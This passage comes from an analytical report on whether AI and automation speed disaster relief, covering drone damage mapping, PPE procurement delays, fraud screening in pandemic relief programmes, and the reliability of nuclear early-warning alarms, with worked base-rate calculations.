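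At Dekle Beach, the drone team reduced the resolution of its images to send them sooner, but the researchers judged the model's results invalid and did not pass them on. When they later ran the model on the full-resolution images, 83 per cent of the damage labels were different. The building footprints were also misaligned with the images, and correcting this by hand changed 39 per cent of the labels.

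Emergency managers had trouble using the results they did receive. During Debby, the operations centre had one mapping specialist, who was soon overloaded, and few other people could read the map files. For Helene, the researchers added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses.

The researchers later trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies. The practitioners asked only one question about how the model had been evaluated and were more interested in whether its output would fit their existing work. Of the 21 who answered a survey, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season and eleven said they might. The researchers now recommend taking computers into the field so that teams can analyse images on the spot and send only the results. They have not yet measured whether the system improved the response.

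### Did the maps change any decisions?

A faster map speeds up relief only if responders are waiting for it. If they already know which streets have collapsed but have no excavators, getting the map four hours earlier makes no difference. Faster mapping should help most where roads and phones are out and nobody has reported the damage.

Automated damage mapping may have sped up relief in Turkey in 2023. Parametric Architecture's *How AI and satellite imagery is helping disaster response efforts?* reports that UN search-and-rescue staff used xView2, a model that works from satellite images, to find damaged areas they had not known about. A manager at STM, a Turkish defence company, told Daily Sabah (2023) that its software had helped direct rescuers to collapsed buildings, though STM was describing its own product. Neither account shows how many people the teams reached sooner. A developer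 of xView2 told MIT Technology Review (2023) that first responders were reluctant to trust a model working from satellite images.

Image-based assessments can also make decisions worse. After Hurricane Laura in 2020, people mislabelled drone images of Lake Charles, Louisiana, and repairable houses were demolished as a result. Manzini and colleagues, who cite the case from a National Academies study, add that the agencies involved then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters. A model's false positives could do the same harm if nobody visits the building.

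The clearest case of an AI map shaping aid comes from the charity GiveDirectly. Its US director told CBS News that after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, it chose areas for $1,000 payments by comparing satellite maps of flooding and roof damage with poverty data. Google's SKAI software identified the damage. The charity paid 1,636 families, according to GiveDirectly's *Cash Relief for Hurricane Survivors* (2024).

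GiveDirectly needed seven months to find and pay 6,363 people after Hurricanes Harvey and Maria in 2017. By 2024 the work took days, according to Fortune (2024). Much of the time saved probably came from an app that many recipients already used to manage food benefits. In 2024 staff enrolled people remotely and paid them through the app, whereas in 2017 they had enrolled people in person and handed out debit cards. GiveDirectly could measure the map's effect by using the same app everywhere but choosing recipients with the map in some areas and through local officials in others.

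## Can AI make emergency administration and supply faster?

Much of a disaster response is office work. Staff compile updates from many agencies into situation reports, buy equipment, keep track of stock, fill shifts, open case files for survivors and process their claims for aid. AI can already do parts of each of these jobs. But faster paperwork does little good if the delay comes from a missing signature, a full warehouse or a worldwide shortage.

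### What the products do

Language models are most useful for the reading and writing involved in emergency administration. Emergency operations centres use software to log events and requests, and some of it now includes an assistant that summarises the log, drafts the situation report and answers questions about it. Other products copy details from forms, receipts and handwritten notes into case files, or help survivors find aid programmes. Forecasting tools predict days ahead where a storm will cut off power, so utilities can move crews and equipment into place. Matching software assigns volunteers to jobs by skill and availability.

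These examples come from *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a survey by the American research institute RAND (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers divided emergency management into 45 kinds of task and looked for AI products that could help with each. Between October 2025 and March 2026, they searched with language models, company databases and lists of conference exhibitors, and asked experts for recommendations. They found 1,892 candidates and kept 1,179 products from 717 companies.

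About 53 per cent of the products support response, 36 per cent recovery and only 12 per cent preparedness, although emergency managers spend most of their time on preparedness. There are also few products for work that several organisations share. A family whose house has flooded may deal with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), a federal loan agency, the state and several charities, but most case-management software tracks only one organisation's dealings with the family. Jensen and colleagues found just one product that helps the organisations that manage volunteers and donations to coordinate.

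About 62 per cent of the products need technical work to connect them to the customer's existing systems, and only 15 per cent work straight away. Roughly one in five needs another product to function, and most stop working without an internet connection. Few companies publish prices. Nearly three-quarters of the products are in use at several sites or in several countries, but many of the customers work outside emergency management. Most state and local emergency offices are at the earliest stage of adoption, and those furthest ahead tend to be in larger and richer places.

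Jensen and colleagues relied almost entirely on public information and did not test any product's performance. They write that nobody yet knows how well language models suit emergency management. A current model can turn pages of field notes into a readable report in seconds, but an official still has to check it. If writing a report by hand takes an hour and checking a draft against the original messages takes 25 minutes, the model saves about 35 minutes. Mary Jo Flynn-Nevins, an officer of the American emergency managers' association, warned in *Newsweek* that vendors often demonstrate their products with cleaner data than they would get in a real emergency.

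### Does procedure or staff work cause the delay?

Pahlka argues that officials are slow largely because so much procedure has built up around their work. In what she calls a "cascade of rigidity", each layer of the hierarchy interprets a law more strictly than the layer above, even though the law leaves room for judgement. Officials do this because they expect to be blamed for taking risks but not for causing delays.

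Her main example is an American law on information security. Software teams are supposed to choose the relevant protective measures from a list of about 300. In practice, compliance officers insist on all 300, and the managers who have to sign off each launch lack the expertise to judge the teams' choices. This can add months or years to a project and takes time away from testing, which would do more for security. A launch needs approval from everyone in the chain, so any one person can block it.

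If Pahlka is right, a tool that drafts documents faster will mostly get them into the same approval queue sooner. She does not want to abolish safeguards, but she thinks the skill of the people applying the rules matters more than how strict the rules are. However, her examples come mostly from federal software and hiring, and governments often relax their rules in an emergency.

### Buying protective equipment in 2020

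The UK's purchase of masks, gowns and gloves during COVID-19 is a good test of her argument. *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026) describes how the system in England failed. Before the pandemic, a state-owned company, Supply Chain Coordination Ltd, supplied about half of England's 226 NHS trusts. Its technology was outdated, and it could not readily see its stock, demand or deliveries. In March 2020 critical equipment was reaching hospitals late or not at all, so the health department set up its own buying operation, the PPE (personal protective equipment) Cell.

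Cabinet Office officials warned against a public appeal for suppliers unless the department had a way to sort the offers. Ministers made the appeal anyway, and about 25,000 offers arrived in roughly 15 weeks. The table shows the status of the offers still under consideration on one day in May.

| Stage | Offers |
|---|---|
| Ready for examination | about 2,400 |
| Under assessment | 6,063 |
| With the technical assurance team | 577 |
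| In active negotiation | 371 |
| Contract being awarded | 3 |

About 90 per cent of these offers were in the first two stages. A standard result about queues, known as Little's law, gives a rough idea of how long an offer spent there:

average time = offers in the queue / offers arriving per day

With about 8,460 offers in the queue and 240 arriving each day, the average wait works out to about 35 days. The formula assumes a steady queue, and this one was not steady, but the result fits Hallett's finding that even good offers took weeks to process.

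Slow staff work was a large part of the delay in this case, and software could have reduced it. Many offers were not credible, and a program could have rejected those with no safety certificate or grouped those for the same product. Scotland introduced an online portal in April that automated part of this work. The portal probably saved staff time, but faster sorting does not produce more good offers, and the Scottish health service signed only one contract from its unsolicited offers. Gareth Rhys Williams, the government's chief commercial officer, suspected that the British appeal had produced little more than officials could have obtained by inviting selected companies to a meeting, as they did for ventilators.

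The English process also had eight steps, each handled by a different team, and each offer had to finish one step before starting the next. Four two-day checks take eight days in sequence but only two if different people do them simultaneously. The department could have run checks at the same time without any new technology.

With faster sorting, offers would soon have been waiting for spending approval instead. Two accounting officers, who are responsible for how a department spends public money, handled offers under £100 million, which were the vast majority. They had to read up to a dozen documents for each offer, and dealt with 11 offers on their busiest day. Even at that rate, they would have needed 34 days to clear all 371 offers in negotiation if these had been ready for approval at once.

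AI could have made some of the accounting officers' work easier. The Treasury wanted them to avoid paying more than 25 per cent above the average price, but officials had too much information to process and never matched the price data accurately to the types of equipment. Language models should be good at sorting thousands of differently worded product descriptions into standard categories. The officers would still have had to make a personal judgement about each purchase.

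Sometimes the delay came from ministers. In July 2020 a plan to expand testing laboratories was still awaiting approval when the health department raised its target from 500,000 tests a day to 800,000, so staff had to rewrite the plan. The Cabinet Office minister, Lord Agnew, complained that he had less than a day to approve more than £1 billion. A language model could have rewritten the plan in minutes, but the official who drafted it blamed the delay on ministers' indecision about the target. Departments also made decisions one after another that they could have made at the same time.

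Limits on storage, staff and supply can also reduce the benefit of faster buying. On 18 March 2020 Unipart, the company that ran England's distribution centres, warned that it lacked the space and staff to process any more equipment. Faster orders that week would have sent more equipment to warehouses that were already overloaded. The Army and a second logistics company helped relieve the warehouses, but the number of delivery points in England then grew from 226 trusts to about 58,000 sites as the government began supplying care homes and others. Ventilators were hard to buy because supply was limited. Officials placed the first contracts with their usual suppliers on 9 March and had largely exhausted that option three days later.

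The British case therefore supports only part of Pahlka's argument. Officials invented the eight steps during the crisis; the steps had not built up over decades. One manager wrote in April that they had "designed the least efficient process possible". Many of the nearly 800 people involved had never bought medical equipment, so officials divided the work into small tasks that each person could learn quickly. In July the department reorganised the staff into teams that each bought one type of equipment. This worked better, but the worst of the emergency had passed. The excessive procedure resulted from a lack of trained people, which fits Pahlka's view that skill matters more than rules.

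Dropping the approvals would also have carried risks. In March 2020 the office of Stephen Barclay, the minister in charge of public spending, expressed "deep discomfort" that the health department had apparently not done enough to check the safety of a $20 million batch of equipment. The office felt it had to approve the purchase anyway because officials said only two weeks of stock remained.

### Why the Inquiry wants shared data

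The UK's governments spent about £14.9 billion on protective equipment and wasted almost £10 billion of it, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026). Better data would probably have helped most with deciding how much to buy. A buyer can work out an order as

order = expected use + reserve − stock held − stock already on order

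Suppose hospitals need 100 million masks, including a reserve, and hold 20 million, so the right order is 80 million. England had four buying operations (the old supply company and three teams in the PPE Cell) and no adequate system to coordinate them. If each saw the same shortage but not the others' orders, together they would buy 320 million masks. This is an extreme case, but Hallett found that the lack of coordination increased the risk of buying too much. The teams also sometimes bid against each other, which raised prices.

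Forecasting software could help estimate how much equipment will be used, but only with the right data. Demand for the supply company's hand gel rose by about 4,500 per cent, so a model trained on orders from normal years would have been useless. Orders placed during the crisis were also misleading, because the company's staff believed that hospitals were asking for more than they needed. A useful forecast would have required records of how much equipment hospitals and care homes were actually using.

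Hallett therefore recommends that within three years (by July 2029) the UK's four governments have digital systems that can exchange data. At a minimum, the systems should show stockpiles, usage rates, deliveries and spending in real time, warn of substandard equipment, and automatically compare and sort offers from suppliers (Dunton, 2026, *Covid Inquiry*). Hallett separately recommends that the governments create new emergency buying and distribution arrangements, including automated sorting, within 12 months. The UK government said it would consider the recommendations and respond in due course.

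Most of this is ordinary data sharing, which can work without AI. In April 2020 NHS England set up a panel of senior regional staff that met daily to allocate centrally purchased ventilators by clinical need. Hallett called this a sensible response, although doctors sometimes received ventilator models they had not trained on. Shared data can't make up for missing supplies, as American states found when they received fewer vaccine doses than the planning figures in Tiberius.

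Better data would not have prevented all the waste either. On 21 March 2020 the head of one buying team was told to buy as much equipment as possible because people were dying. The government chose to risk buying too much, and a more accurate forecast might not have changed that choice.

### What it costs to replace a system

FEMA's experience with one system suggests that three years is a short time to build and connect systems across four governments. Federal, state and local officials use FEMA's crisis management system to enter information about a disaster and view it on shared dashboards. According to *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response* (Daftari, 2026), FEMA estimated that rebuilding parts of the system would cost $16 million to $25 million and take 24 to 36 months. It decided to move to a cloud service from the company Juvare.

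The service may not be cheaper. A forecast listed in HigherGov's *FEMA Crisis Management System Software as a Service* put its value at $20 million to $50 million, though the two figures don't cover the same things. According to the award notice in HigherGov's *Justification and Approval Crisis Management System SaaS*, the service includes hosting, maintenance and support for about 28,000 users. The purchase wasn't quick either. FEMA expected to award the contract by 30 December 2025, but the notice appeared in May 2026, even though FEMA had not held a competition.

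Juvare's predecessor, ESi, already supplied the system in 2021, when FEMA was considering alternatives. Switching was difficult partly because security authorisation for a new system generally took six to twelve months, and FEMA would have had to run the old and new systems side by side in the meantime, according to a federal notice from that year reproduced by SAM Daily (2021). AI coding tools could shorten a rebuild, but they would not remove the wait for authorisation. If a 24-month project includes 12 months for authorisation, halving the time spent on everything else would still leave a total of 18 months.

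A late approval can also shut down a working system. FEMA's field staff used a program called FACT to record damage to buildings and the needs of people in shelters. FEMA planned to retire FACT and move its data elsewhere, but an internal funding memorandum was not approved in time. The contract lapsed, and the system shut down before the data had been moved, according to FEMA's *Justification for Exception to Fair Opportunity* (2026). In May 2026, FEMA was preparing to pay the same contractor to restart FACT so that staff could retrieve the data and then close the system properly. Only that contractor had access to the saved copies of the system. The delay was in approving the memorandum, so a tool that drafted it faster would not have kept FACT running.

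## Does AI reduce fraud in emergency spending or increase it?

Emergency relief attracts fraud because governments usually speed up payments by dropping checks. In 2020 they invited millions of people and businesses they knew little about to apply for money, often on the applicant's word alone. Software can restore some checks with little delay, and many of the checks that would have helped most in the pandemic were simple comparisons with existing records. More ambitious screening catches more fraud, but it also flags honest claimants, who can go without money for weeks if nobody has time to review their cases.

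The UK lost an estimated £10.9 billion to fraud and error in its COVID-19 spending and has recovered £1.8 billion, according to the final report of the government's Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner, *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (HM Treasury, 2025). That estimate is about 3 per cent of the roughly £380 billion spent, and officials think the true loss is higher.

A lack of checks left the UK's Bounce Back Loan Scheme exposed to fraud. The government launched it within two weeks of the Chancellor proposing it. Small businesses could borrow a quarter of their annual turnover, up to £50,000. They declared the turnover themselves, and small companies did not have to file the accounts that would have let a bank check it. The government guaranteed the whole loan, so banks had little financial reason to look for fraud.

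Banks in the UK's Bounce Back Loan Scheme had no shared way to check whether an applicant had already borrowed from another lender until June 2020, after they had paid out most of the money. A flag for inactive companies followed in July, after they had paid out 69 per cent of the money. Estimates of fraud and error in the scheme run as high as £2.8 billion of the £46.5 billion lent. Hayhoe thinks an earlier check for duplicate loans could by itself have prevented hundreds of millions of pounds of losses. That check requires a shared list of borrowers but does not require AI.

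### The $79 billion estimate

The US Congress created the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC) in March 2020 to oversee relief spending. Its *PRAC Issues Fraud Prevention Alert* (2025) also relies on a simple check, and estimates that two business loan programmes and pandemic unemployment insurance paid out about $79 billion in potential identity fraud.

The committee took a random sample of 662,000 records from 67.5 million funded applications. It sent the Social Security Administration each applicant's name, Social Security number and, where available, date of birth, and asked whether the number was real and matched the other details. Nearly 24,000 records, about 3.6 per cent, failed. The committee estimated from these that applicants had used more than 1.4 million stolen or invalid numbers. It left out more than 11,000 records of people who had died, because some may have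 been alive when they applied.

The check used identity matching and involved no machine learning, although the committee used statistical modelling to scale up the result. Some of the $79 billion may have gone to honest applicants, because a typing error or a change of surname can produce a mismatch. The check would also have missed a thief who had a victim's correct name, number and date of birth.

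GAO has estimated that fraud costs the federal government $233 billion to $521 billion a year, Federal News Network reports. This much larger figure sometimes appears alongside the previous one, but it covers all federal spending and is not an estimate of pandemic fraud.

### How the Fraud Prevention Engine works

PRAC has since built a screening system that does use machine learning. *Statement of Kenneth R. Dieffenbach* (2026), testimony to Congress by the committee's executive director, describes the system's three main parts. Fixed rules flag problems such as an invalid Social Security number. Supervised models learn from known fraud cases and look for similar applications. Unsupervised models, which don't use known cases, look for anomalies such as a bank account shared by supposedly unrelated applicants.

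Rules catch only what somebody thought of in advance, supervised models may miss new kinds of schemes, and unsupervised models may flag honest people whose circumstances are unusual. Looking for connections between applications is probably the most useful addition to ordinary checks. In one case, more than 100 applicants in 24 states filed over 450 applications and obtained $2.6 million in loans. An official reading those applications one at a time might have noticed nothing wrong.

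The engine can review about 20,000 applications a second, so it could process all 67.5 million funded applications in under an hour. It gives each application a risk score, and PRAC then tells the agency whether it found no issues, an irregularity or signs of a fraud scheme. People still have to investigate the flagged cases.

Dieffenbach estimates that the engine would have flagged potentially tens of billions of dollars in payments if it had existed in March 2020. The estimate comes from a proof of concept, and the developers trained the engine on about 5 million applications to one of the pandemic loan programmes. Those applications, and the fraud cases that followed, were not available in March 2020. The rules would have worked from the first day, but the supervised models would have had much less to learn from. Dieffenbach also gives no figure for how many honest applicants the engine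 would have flagged.

### How often is a flag right?

Suppose a government receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 5 per cent are fraudulent. A model catches 80 per cent of the frauds and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the honest claims. It stops 40,000 frauds, misses 10,000 and delays 28,500 honest claimants. About 58 per cent of its flags are correct.

That share depends heavily on the base rate, which can vary widely between programmes run by the same office. California's Employment Development Department's *Fraud Deterrence and Detection Activities* (2021) put fraud at 0.74 per cent of payments in regular unemployment insurance and 24.42 per cent in the federal emergency programme, which lacked the regular programme's safeguards. The table applies the same hypothetical model to each rate. It treats the rates as shares of claims, which is an approximation because they are shares of money.

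| Share of claims that are fraudulent | Frauds stopped | Honest claimants delayed | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74% (regular programme) | 5,920 | 29,778 | 17% |
| 5% (example above) | 40,000 | 28,500 | 58% |
| 24.42% (emergency programme) | 195,360 | 22,674 | 90% |

Whether to hold a flagged payment depends on what the delay does to an honest claimant. If *p* is the chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent, *A* is the money saved by stopping a fraud and *H* is the harm of delaying an honest claim, holding the payment is worthwhile when *p* × *A* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*. This is the same as

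*p* > *H* / (*A* + *H*)

If stopping a fraud saves $2,000 and a delay does $1,000 of harm, *p* has to exceed one-third to justify holding a payment. The model's flags would meet that threshold in the emergency programme but not in the regular one, where it would be better to pay first and investigate afterwards.

The harm also grows with the length of the delay, which depends on staffing. The 5 per cent example produces 68,500 flags. If each takes 20 minutes, 100 staff reviewing them for seven hours a day would need about 33 working days, and an honest claimant at the end of the queue would wait more than six weeks.

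### Frozen claims in California and Michigan

California checked unemployment claims too little at first and later suspended too many. It paid about $810 million on claims in prisoners' names because for months it did not compare claimants with lists of prisoners, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California failed to heed warnings of unemployment benefit fraud for months* (2021). Around the end of 2020, the state screened its existing claims and flagged about 3.5 million as potentially fraudulent. It had already disqualified nearly 2 million of these and suspended payment on about 1.4 million more, according to CBS News' *1.4 Million Virus Unemployment Claims Suspended In California*.

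The California Senate Republican Caucus' *EDD Systemic Failure Timeline* (2024), a partisan account, says that an algorithm picked out the claims and the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) suspended them all without review. It is unclear whether the algorithm used machine learning. The department's *Fraud Tools Assessment* names Thomson Reuters software and the identity service ID.me as its main screening tools, but the department keeps the criteria for judging these tools confidential.

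The department told about 1.1 million of the suspended claimants to verify their identity. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2022), which advises the state legislature, found that the department had stopped their payments without warning, and that more than 600,000 of them had legitimate claims but missed weeks of payments. So at least 55 per cent of these flags were wrong, compared with 42 per cent in the worked example.

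The real share of legitimate claims was probably higher, because failing to respond doesn't prove fraud. By 18 February 2021, about 454,000 people had never opened the email asking them to verify their identity, according to the Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) notes that some claimants had already used up their benefits and had little reason to reply, while others may have given up after trying to send documents. The department counted such people as fraudulent when it estimated $1.3 billion of fraud in regular state benefits, but the Legislative Analyst's Office thought the true figure might be as low as $100 million. The department's claim that its screening prevented up to $60 billion in fraud needs similar caution, since some of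 the blocked claims may have been honest.

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's MiDAS system issued findings of fraud in unemployment claims, many without human review, and the state demanded repayment and heavy penalties. Tens of thousands of these findings were wrong. Claimants wrongly suspended in California could at least recover their money by proving who they were, but people in Michigan had to overturn a finding of fraud. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people harmed by the false findings could sue the state for damages.

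Britain created a similar problem without any sophisticated software. To stop businesses from escaping their pandemic loans, the government objected whenever a company with an outstanding loan applied to dissolve. Hayhoe's report for HM Treasury says that this led about 70,000 companies to repay or withdraw their applications. But about 180,000 remained blocked, including many that had failed honestly, and officials had no clear way to distinguish these from the frauds. The UK government's *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026) accepts that it should let the honest companies dissolve and describes work on how to do so.

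### What AI gives fraudsters

Most of the pandemic money went out before generative AI was widely available, and fraudsters did not need it. In September 2020 the US Labor Department was already warning of criminals using stolen and synthetic identities (which mix real and invented details), according to a reply from California's benefits department published by the California State Auditor. The pandemic losses therefore show how much money weak checks can cost, but not how much AI would add to those losses.

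AI makes several parts of committing fraud easier. One person can now produce thousands of different payslips or business descriptions, and software can fill in the forms. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit said that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, including fake identity documents meant to get past their checks. In 2025 the US Education Department tightened identity checks on student aid after colleges reported waves of fake online students, some of whom used AI to hand in coursework. Student aid is a routine programme, but an emergency scheme that accepts online applications would be open to the same method.

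AI most threatens checks that rely on evidence the applicant supplies. The UK's transport department, for example, asks for photographs as proof when it pays grants for electric vehicle chargers. It built an AI tool to find claims that reuse a picture, according to the National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025). The tool recovered small sums. A fraudster who generates a new picture for each claim would probably get past it, but a site inspection would still catch the fraud. Cloned voices and faces threaten telephone and video checks in the same way. AI is much less useful for getting past checks against records the government already holds, unless the fraudster has stolen a real person's details.

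Automated fraud can also delay relief even when the screening works. If criminals added 100,000 AI-generated applications to the earlier example and the model caught 80 per cent of them, the review queue would grow from 68,500 cases to 148,500, and the time to clear it from 33 working days to about 71. Officials could save time by rejecting flagged claims automatically, but that would repeat Michigan's mistake.

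### Can checks before payment keep pace?

Some checks make payments faster. According to the California State Auditor, Californians filed 9.9 million unemployment claims online from March to September 2020, and the benefits department's software could process only a little over half of them without help from staff. After the department introduced ID.me, an identity check, it processed more than 90 per cent of applications automatically, LAist (2021) reported from the same audit. The auditor also found that the new check was a barrier to many legitimate applicants. An automated check can speed up relief for most people, but those who fail it need a quick way to reach a person.

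British public bodies mostly look for fraud after they have paid. Of 14 government tools that the National Audit Office examined, 11 looked for incorrect payments already made, two tried to prevent them and one did both. Checking before payment usually requires live data from other agencies and enough staff to resolve flagged cases before payments are due. Checking afterwards is easier to set up, but the government then has to recover the money, which seems hard judging by the £1.8 billion recovered so far.

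Agencies are slow to share data even where the law allows it. By June 2025 the UK had run 28 fraud pilots under one data-sharing law, and only four had become routine. Thirteen of the others concerned one-off spending such as COVID-19 schemes and would not normally have continued, so four out of 15 is a fairer count. The official timeline for an agreement is about 20 weeks, and officials told the auditors that it can take months or even years. The Bounce Back Loan Scheme took two weeks to launch, so data-sharing agreements would have to be in place before an emergency to be of much use in its first weeks.

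Matching records also creates work. When the UK's education department checked more than 250,000 apprenticeships against tax records, it could not confirm 7 per cent of them, and it did not yet know whether the cause was fraud or mismatched data. A government that withheld relief from everyone whose records it could not confirm would be treating poor records as evidence of dishonesty.

The California State Auditor advised the state to decide in advance which fraud checks it can relax in a recession. The British government has also begun to prepare. It accepted Hayhoe's recommendation to make data sharing faster in a crisis, and it plans to make small companies file profit and loss accounts from April 2028, which would let officials check the turnover that loan applicants declare. Governments could also pay a small first instalment at once and the rest after the checks. If the first instalment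 is a quarter of the total, the government loses only that quarter to a fraud that the checks catch, and honest claimants have something to live on while they wait.

### Favouritism in contracts

Screening applicants does little to stop officials from favouring their friends. A company that wins a contract through a minister's acquaintance may be real, with a valid bank account and accurate paperwork, so it would pass every check described above. Hayhoe's review for HM Treasury left allegations of cronyism in protective-equipment contracts outside its scope. PRAC is exploring how to detect corruption and rigged bids, but its engine began by screening applications from people and businesses seeking relief.

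Software that looks for favouritism needs data on the people awarding the money. The Open Contracting Partnership, which promotes openness in public buying, lists 73 warning signs of fraud and corruption in contracts, and expects that new British procurement data will make it possible to calculate 43 of them. But the Cabinet Office told the National Audit Office that the law prevents it from using its network-analysis tool to look for links between officials and suppliers. Favouritism is even harder to detect in an emergency, because when a government suspends competitive bidding, a lack of rival bids no longer distinguishes a suspicious contract from an ordinary one. Hayhoe recommended publishing each contract's value and purpose and the supplier's ultimate owner, which would at least let journalists and losing bidders look for connections that officials have missed or do not want to find.

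## Would AI make a nuclear crisis easier to manage?

A false alarm of nuclear attack could lead a government to start a war by mistake, and real attacks are very rare. AI may help officers interpret sensor data faster and dismiss some false alarms. But in the best-documented American false alarms of the Cold War, officers found the error mainly by comparing separate sources, and a badly designed AI system could make that comparison harder. There seem to be no published results from AI in a working nuclear warning system, so the evidence comes from past alarms, calculations and simulated crises.

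### From sensor to president

Nuclear warning follows the same response chain as other emergencies, but in minutes. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), described how the American system worked. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor and compared it with the heat patterns of earlier launches. Ground radars then tracked the missile. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts, including those at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. The satellites and one type of radar also sent their data directly to all four posts.

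When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the command posts held a conference, and each higher level of conference brought in more senior people. The table covers January 1979 to June 1980.

| Type of conference | Number held |
|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference, with senior officers | 4 |
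| Missile attack conference, with the president | 0 |

Officers dealt with nearly seven routine cases a day because the satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, and many other things produce similar heat. A decaying rocket body, a computer test, a Soviet training launch and a faulty chip prompted the four threat assessment conferences, none of which concerned an attack.

A land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine could have taken less. If a president wants the option of launching American missiles before the incoming ones destroy them, detection, assessment, the decision and sending the order all have to fit into that time. If detection and assessment take 8 minutes and sending the order takes 5, a 30-minute flight leaves at most 17 minutes for the decision, and a 15-minute flight leaves at most 2.

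### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines, because a test scenario had entered the live warning system. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House memorandum, relays the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that data directly from the sensors did not match the display. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. Officers concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane had taken off by then, but no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated.

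The next failure came from a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s. Early on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed 2 missiles and then 200, according to Brown's account to Carter in *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980). Bomber crews started their engines as a precaution. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards it showed 220 as having already landed.

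Officers had several reasons to doubt the 1980 warning. The sensors detected no attack, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. NORAD's screen never showed the false data, so its staff could truthfully report no attack but could not see the false data they were sending to everyone else.

Duty officers suspected an error from the start of the June alarm, but the alarm did not formally end until the threat assessment conference finished 32 minutes after the first false display. A land-based missile would have taken about as long to arrive. NORAD then changed its software to catch the fault, but the change failed when the fault recurred on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

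Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the false data. In 1985, GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". It reported that the chip cost 46 cents and the fixes more than $16 million. Both judgements can be true, because a premature reaction such as starting bomber engines can be reversed. But an opponent watching bombers prepare during a real crisis might not know that a chip was the cause. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Soviet leaders complained about the danger of the false warnings, and Brown told Carter that such warnings were virtually inevitable.

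### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that checked the satellite warnings, had to decide whether they were real. Relations between the superpowers were very tense. Soviet radars gave at most about 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites were supposed to extend this to perhaps 30.

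Petrov judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he took no action. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the more established ground radars showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. The radars could not have confirmed an attack until minutes later, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence at first. Unlike the American officers, he had to rely mostly on his understanding of the enemy's strategy and of his own equipment.

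The likely cause was sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that the satellite, the American missile fields and the sun were in line at that moment, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight into the sensor. This is their inference, but it fits the Soviet Union's apparent decision the following year to start watching the same missile fields with another satellite from a very different angle, since the two satellites could not both see the reflection at once.

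Petrov's decision may not have prevented a nuclear war, although it is often credited with doing so. His superiors might have doubted the warning too, and nobody knows exactly what launch arrangements were in force at the time. His reasoning could also have failed against an enemy who began with a small attack.

### How likely is an attack when the alarm sounds?

Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million. A detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, the chance that an alarm is real is

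(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

Over 100 million days, the detector would catch 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would mean an attack. The one-in-a-million daily chance of an attack is an assumption, since no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack from which to estimate the real rate.

Halving a detector's false alarms raises the chance that an alarm is real only from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. For an alarm to be as likely to be real as false, the detector could give a false alarm only about once in a million days. Nobody could confirm such a low rate from experience, because 95 per cent confidence would require about 3 million days, or more than 8,000 years, without a false alarm.

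A second sensor helps much more if its errors are independent of the first's. If they are, and the second sensor is as good as the first, both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, and an alarm from both would be real about 99 per cent of the time. But requiring both to agree would miss about 2 per cent of attacks instead of 1 per cent. The benefit shrinks quickly if some causes of error affect both sensors.

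| Share of each sensor's false alarms that also affect the other | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 10% | 9% |
| All | 1% |

This is why the American system paired heat-detecting satellites with radars that track objects. Sunlight on clouds can fool an infrared sensor but should not produce a moving object on a radar.

The result also depends on how likely leaders think an attack is before the alarm. If they put the chance that day at one in 1,000, a single alarm from the first detector would imply about a 91 per cent chance that the attack is real. The alarm is far more persuasive even though the detector is no more accurate. That is reasonable if the leaders are right about the danger. If fear or fabricated reports have led them to exaggerate it, they will believe a false alarm when they are most ready to act on it.

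Machine learning faces a related problem because developers have no real nuclear missile attacks to train on. They can use test launches, space launches and simulations, but a real attack might involve far more missiles, decoys and damaged sensors, which would be an extreme case of distribution shift. Developers have much more data on harmless events, such as those behind the thousands of routine conferences. A model may therefore learn to recognise familiar false alarms quite well, while its ability to recognise an attack remains largely untested.

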